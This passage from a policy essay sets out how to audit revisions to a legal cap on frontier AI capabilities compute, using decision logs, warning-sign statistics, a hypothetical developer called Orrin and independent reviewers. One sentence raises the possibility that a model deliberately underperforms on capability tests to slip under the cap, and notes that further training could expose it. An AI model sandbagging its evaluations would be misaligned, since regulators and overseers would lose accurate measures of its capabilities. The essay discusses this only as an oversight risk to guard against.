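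3. Reviewers compare the log with records of contacts, donations and job moves.
4. An independent body asks the regulator for its reasons and publishes the answers.
5. The regulator applies a response that the law set out in advance.

The cap's purpose has to be specific enough that reviewers can tell when a revision conflicts with it. Almost any revision could be justified as "promoting responsible innovation," but if the purpose is to keep capabilities from advancing faster than outsiders can test them, reviewers can check whether a revision would let that happen.

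Some starting measurements already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Those figures cover only 13 to 20 July, and one large training run could distort a single week's figures, so a starting measurement should cover several months.

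Reviewers can check a developer's total against the estimates of five frontier developers' computing capacity in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Another useful check is the split between research and customers that Downing found in Anthropic's share-sale filing, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

Compute shares alone don't show whether a cap is working. Lifland warns of a "software overhang", in which a rule delays training runs but researchers keep improving their algorithms, so progress comes in a burst once the runs go ahead. The regulator therefore also needs measures of capability. OpenAI has published the trend in its pretraining loss, and Kaplan has done the same for Anthropic. Loss doesn't capture the gains from later training, so the record should also include test results.

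The review also has to be frequent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the length of the tasks, mostly software tasks, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold between annual reviews. Leicht doubts that even quarterly reports would be enough in 2027. The regulator could update the log on the day of each decision and hold a full review every quarter.

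California's SB 27 would be much slower. Lifland and colleagues point out that it would not require independent verification of developers' compute figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts, and that the regulator could not audit anyone before then. If the trend continued, AI could complete tasks 32 times as long by that date as it could when the cap began.

Anthropic keeps a small log of this kind for its own safety plans. In an entry for 5 May 2026, it moved one target date from 15 May to 30 September and explained that it had put the resources into a goal with greater safety benefits. Readers can see both dates and the reason, but the company wrote the reason itself. Under a cap, someone outside the company should be required to examine the reason for such a change.

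Matching the log with contacts is hard because a contact shortly before a decision may have had no influence on it. If interested companies contact a minister's office about once a month, at random times, there is a 63% chance of at least one contact in the 30 days before any given decision. Reviewers should look for contact that is unusual for that official, then apply the same test of attribution as in the chip and model cases.

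Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is a good model for requiring officials to give reasons for their decisions. It limits the country's emissions in five-year budgets. A minister can alter a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly since it was set, and must first take advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. A minister who sets a budget at a different level from the committee's recommendation must publish the reasons.

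A revision is easiest to defend when the regulator announced the rule for it beforehand. The AI Futures Project wants governments to adjust compute shares as they measure capabilities. If the regulator has published how it will adjust the shares based on test results, reviewers only have to check the results. A model might deliberately underperform on the tests, but the group thinks testers could often detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks.

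### Warning signs

Each of these signs would justify a closer look, and each can have an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One developer gets most of the waivers | It applied most often, or does unusual but harmless work | Approval rates; treatment of similar applications |
| Work moves into uncapped categories | The developer shifted to safety work or customers, as the law intended | Outside experts' classification of the projects |
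| The enforcement budget falls | Set-up costs have ended, or inspections have become cheaper | Number of inspections and errors found |
| Auditors keep leaving | Their terms ended, or other employers paid more | Exit interviews and next jobs |
| The regulator misses a threshold update | The evidence is unclear, or staff are short | Whether a draft existed, and who stopped it |

Suppose five developers apply equally often and the regulator grants eight waivers without favouring anyone. The chance that one developer gets six or more is below 1%. Luck would be a poor explanation for such a result, but that developer may have applied more often than the others.

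Work in uncapped categories needs the most attention, because countries have long used legal exceptions to get round arms treaties. *Can we rely on law* describes the German "pocket battleship", designed around the tonnage limits in the Treaty of Versailles, and the civilian space programmes that North Korea and Iran used to develop parts for long-range missiles. A capped developer could similarly use safety research and product development to advance the work that the cap restricts.

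Westover and Sheffield suggest that reasonable experts should largely agree on how a definition classifies a project. Reviewers can test this by giving several experts the same sample of projects that have moved out of the capped category. If the experts disagree about most of them, the category they moved into is too vague to stay exempt. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development if they prove too hard to judge.

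### One redefinition, followed for a year

Suppose Orrin is under a 15% cap on capabilities research, the level that Larsen and Dean think could gain about a year. Its fleet stays the same size, and in January it uses the full 15%. A third of that, or 5% of the fleet, goes to making models cheaper to run. This counts as capabilities research because it also makes AI researchers cheaper to run.

In February, two hospital groups ask the regulator to exempt such work on the models they already use, which would lower their bills. In March, a trade association that Orrin belongs to proposes exempting it for all models. In April, a partner in the fund that owns a fifth of Orrin meets the economy minister, and both log the subject as "data-centre investment". At the end of May, the regulator adopts the association's wording and cites the hospitals' bills as its reason.

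| Period | Share Orrin reports | Share under January's definition |
|---|---|---|
| January to May | 15% | 15% |
| June and July | 10% | 15% |
| August to November | 15% | 20% |
| December | 15% | 16% |

Orrin's reported share falls to 10% in June. By August, the company has added enough new training experiments to bring it back to 15%, the same as in January. The company has broken no rule, but its real capabilities research has risen by a third, to 20% of the fleet.

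Reviewers can find the increase by recalculating each disclosure under January's definition. Measuring the chips might not have revealed it, since even a robust audit would have an error of about 6%, by Larsen and Dean's estimate, which is larger than the increase. The log avoids this problem because the regulator had to record in it how much compute the redefinition affected.

A third more compute may speed up research by less than a third. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. With labour fixed, a third more compute multiplies the rate of progress by 1.33 to the power 0.45, which makes it about 14% faster. If Orrin also used the compute to run a third more AI researchers, and they did all the work, progress would be a third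 faster. Over the four months, Orrin would gain as much extra progress as it previously made in two to six weeks.

In October, the independent body asks for the regulator's reasons. The hospitals' letters are genuine and came before any recorded contact with the company or its owner, so the regulator might have granted some exemption anyway. But the hospitals had asked for much less than the association, and the file contains no estimate of how much the broader exemption would speed up research. The regulator cannot supply one by the deadline, so the old definition returns at the end of November. The regulator then exempts only work on models already in hospital use, which accounts for 1% of the fleet.

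The reviewers never find out what the fund's partner said to the minister, but they can still reverse the redefinition because the regulator has not shown that it is compatible with the cap's purpose.

### How often a warning sign is wrong

Suppose influence drives one revision in five, and a warning sign appears in 80% of those revisions and 20% of the rest. For 100 revisions, the numbers are:

| | Warning sign | No warning sign | Total |
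|---|---|---|---|
| Driven by influence | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not driven by influence | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

When a revision is flagged, the probability that it was influenced rises from 20% to 50%, and the absence of a flag lowers that probability to about 6%. The flag is therefore informative, but a reviewer who treated every flag as proof of influence would be wrong half the time.

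The share of flagged revisions that are cases of influence depends on how common influence is among all revisions. If influence drives one revision in 20, the share is 17%, and if it drives half of them, the share is 80%. Nobody knows the rate for AI limits, because governments have revised so few of them and people dispute the causes. Two honest reviewers who assume different rates could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same flag.

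Requiring two signs before flagging a revision would help if the signs were independent. About 13 of the 20 influenced revisions and 3 of the other 80 would show both. About 80% of flags would then be correct, but reviewers would miss 7 of the 20. In practice, the signs often share a cause. A budget cut can drive auditors away and leave nobody to update the threshold, so one decision produces three warning signs.

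### Matching the response to the evidence

If half of all flags are wrong, the response to a flag has to be one that an innocent developer or official can live with. The law could set out five responses:

| Response | When it applies | Cost if nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Every loosening | Some paperwork |
| Delay of 60 days | One warning sign before a loosening takes effect | A harmless project waits |
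| Independent review | A warning sign, or any loosening worth more than 1% of a fleet | Staff time and a longer wait |
| Return to the old rule | No adequate reason by the deadline | A useful revision has to start again |
| Penalties | Proof of a false report, a hidden contact or a bribe | An innocent person or company suffers |

Penalizing every flagged revision would punish 16 legitimate changes along with 16 improper ones. It would also discourage officials from updating the cap, and a cap that isn't updated loosens as algorithms improve. Penalties should therefore require proof of misconduct.

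Returning to the old rule requires less proof, because the regulator isn't accusing anyone. It only has to show that the revision fits the cap's purpose, and can try again if it fails. Reviewers can reasonably delay a loosening of the cap on even weaker evidence. A mistaken delay sets a developer back two months on one project, but nobody can take back what the developer learns from extra research if reviewers wrongly allow it.

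Restoring the old definition did not undo Orrin's gain, for example. Orrin used an extra 5% of its fleet for four months, equivalent to about 1.7% for a full year. The law could reduce Orrin's allowance for the next year by that amount, to 13.3%. This would be fair only if the law had stated from the start that any loosening was provisional, because Orrin relied on a definition the regulator had approved.

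### Who reviews the reviewer

The independent body would become a target for influence once its opinion could stop a waiver. It should therefore log its own contacts, funding and changes of mind, just as it demands of the regulator.

METR (2026) set a good precedent when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could see how METR's opinion had changed during its dealings with the company.

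Secrecy can make a review's findings hard to check. METR could freely share the main conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible aim when the goal is to slow AI down. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. Under a cap, a second body with security clearance should also read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports the findings.

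That second body could re-examine a random sample of the revisions the reviewer had cleared, since a captured reviewer would do most of its damage by clearing revisions it should have flagged. Adding more bodies would soon become absurd, so a better further check would be to publish the log and the disclosures in a form that universities, journalists and rival developers can analyse.

Governments can also weaken a reviewer by being slow to fill its senior posts. Britain's Climate Change Committee had only an interim chair for about two years from June 2023. The delay may have had nothing to do with the committee's advice, but a law could prevent such delays by letting the reviewer's board fill a vacancy if ministers have not done so within three months.

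### When the head of government wants a looser cap

A head of government may be able to replace the regulator, cut its budget and dismiss the reviewer. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside US agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A federal judge ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the officials, partly because the president could have given notice and fired them again.

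In the United States, a reviewer would be safer inside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law, so the office could investigate a revision and publish its findings but could not order the regulator to restore the old rule.

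The statute would have to do that, for example by making every loosening of the cap lapse after 90 days unless the regulator had filed the required evidence and the second body had agreed. It could also let a court decide whether both conditions had been met. A president who wanted a looser cap would then need officials to sign the evidence, and could not succeed by telling them to do nothing. A rival developer still following the old definition would have an obvious reason to sue. Under a treaty, the government would also have to explain the change to its foreign partners.

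An elected leader may have good reasons for wanting a looser cap, or may have promised voters one. The leader should then ask the legislature to change the law. The reviewer should send its findings to legislators and the head of government at the same time, so that legislators don't have to rely on the leader's account of the evidence. If the legislature agrees, the cap will loosen whatever the reviewer found. The starting measurements and the log should stay public, because a later government would need them to restore the cap.
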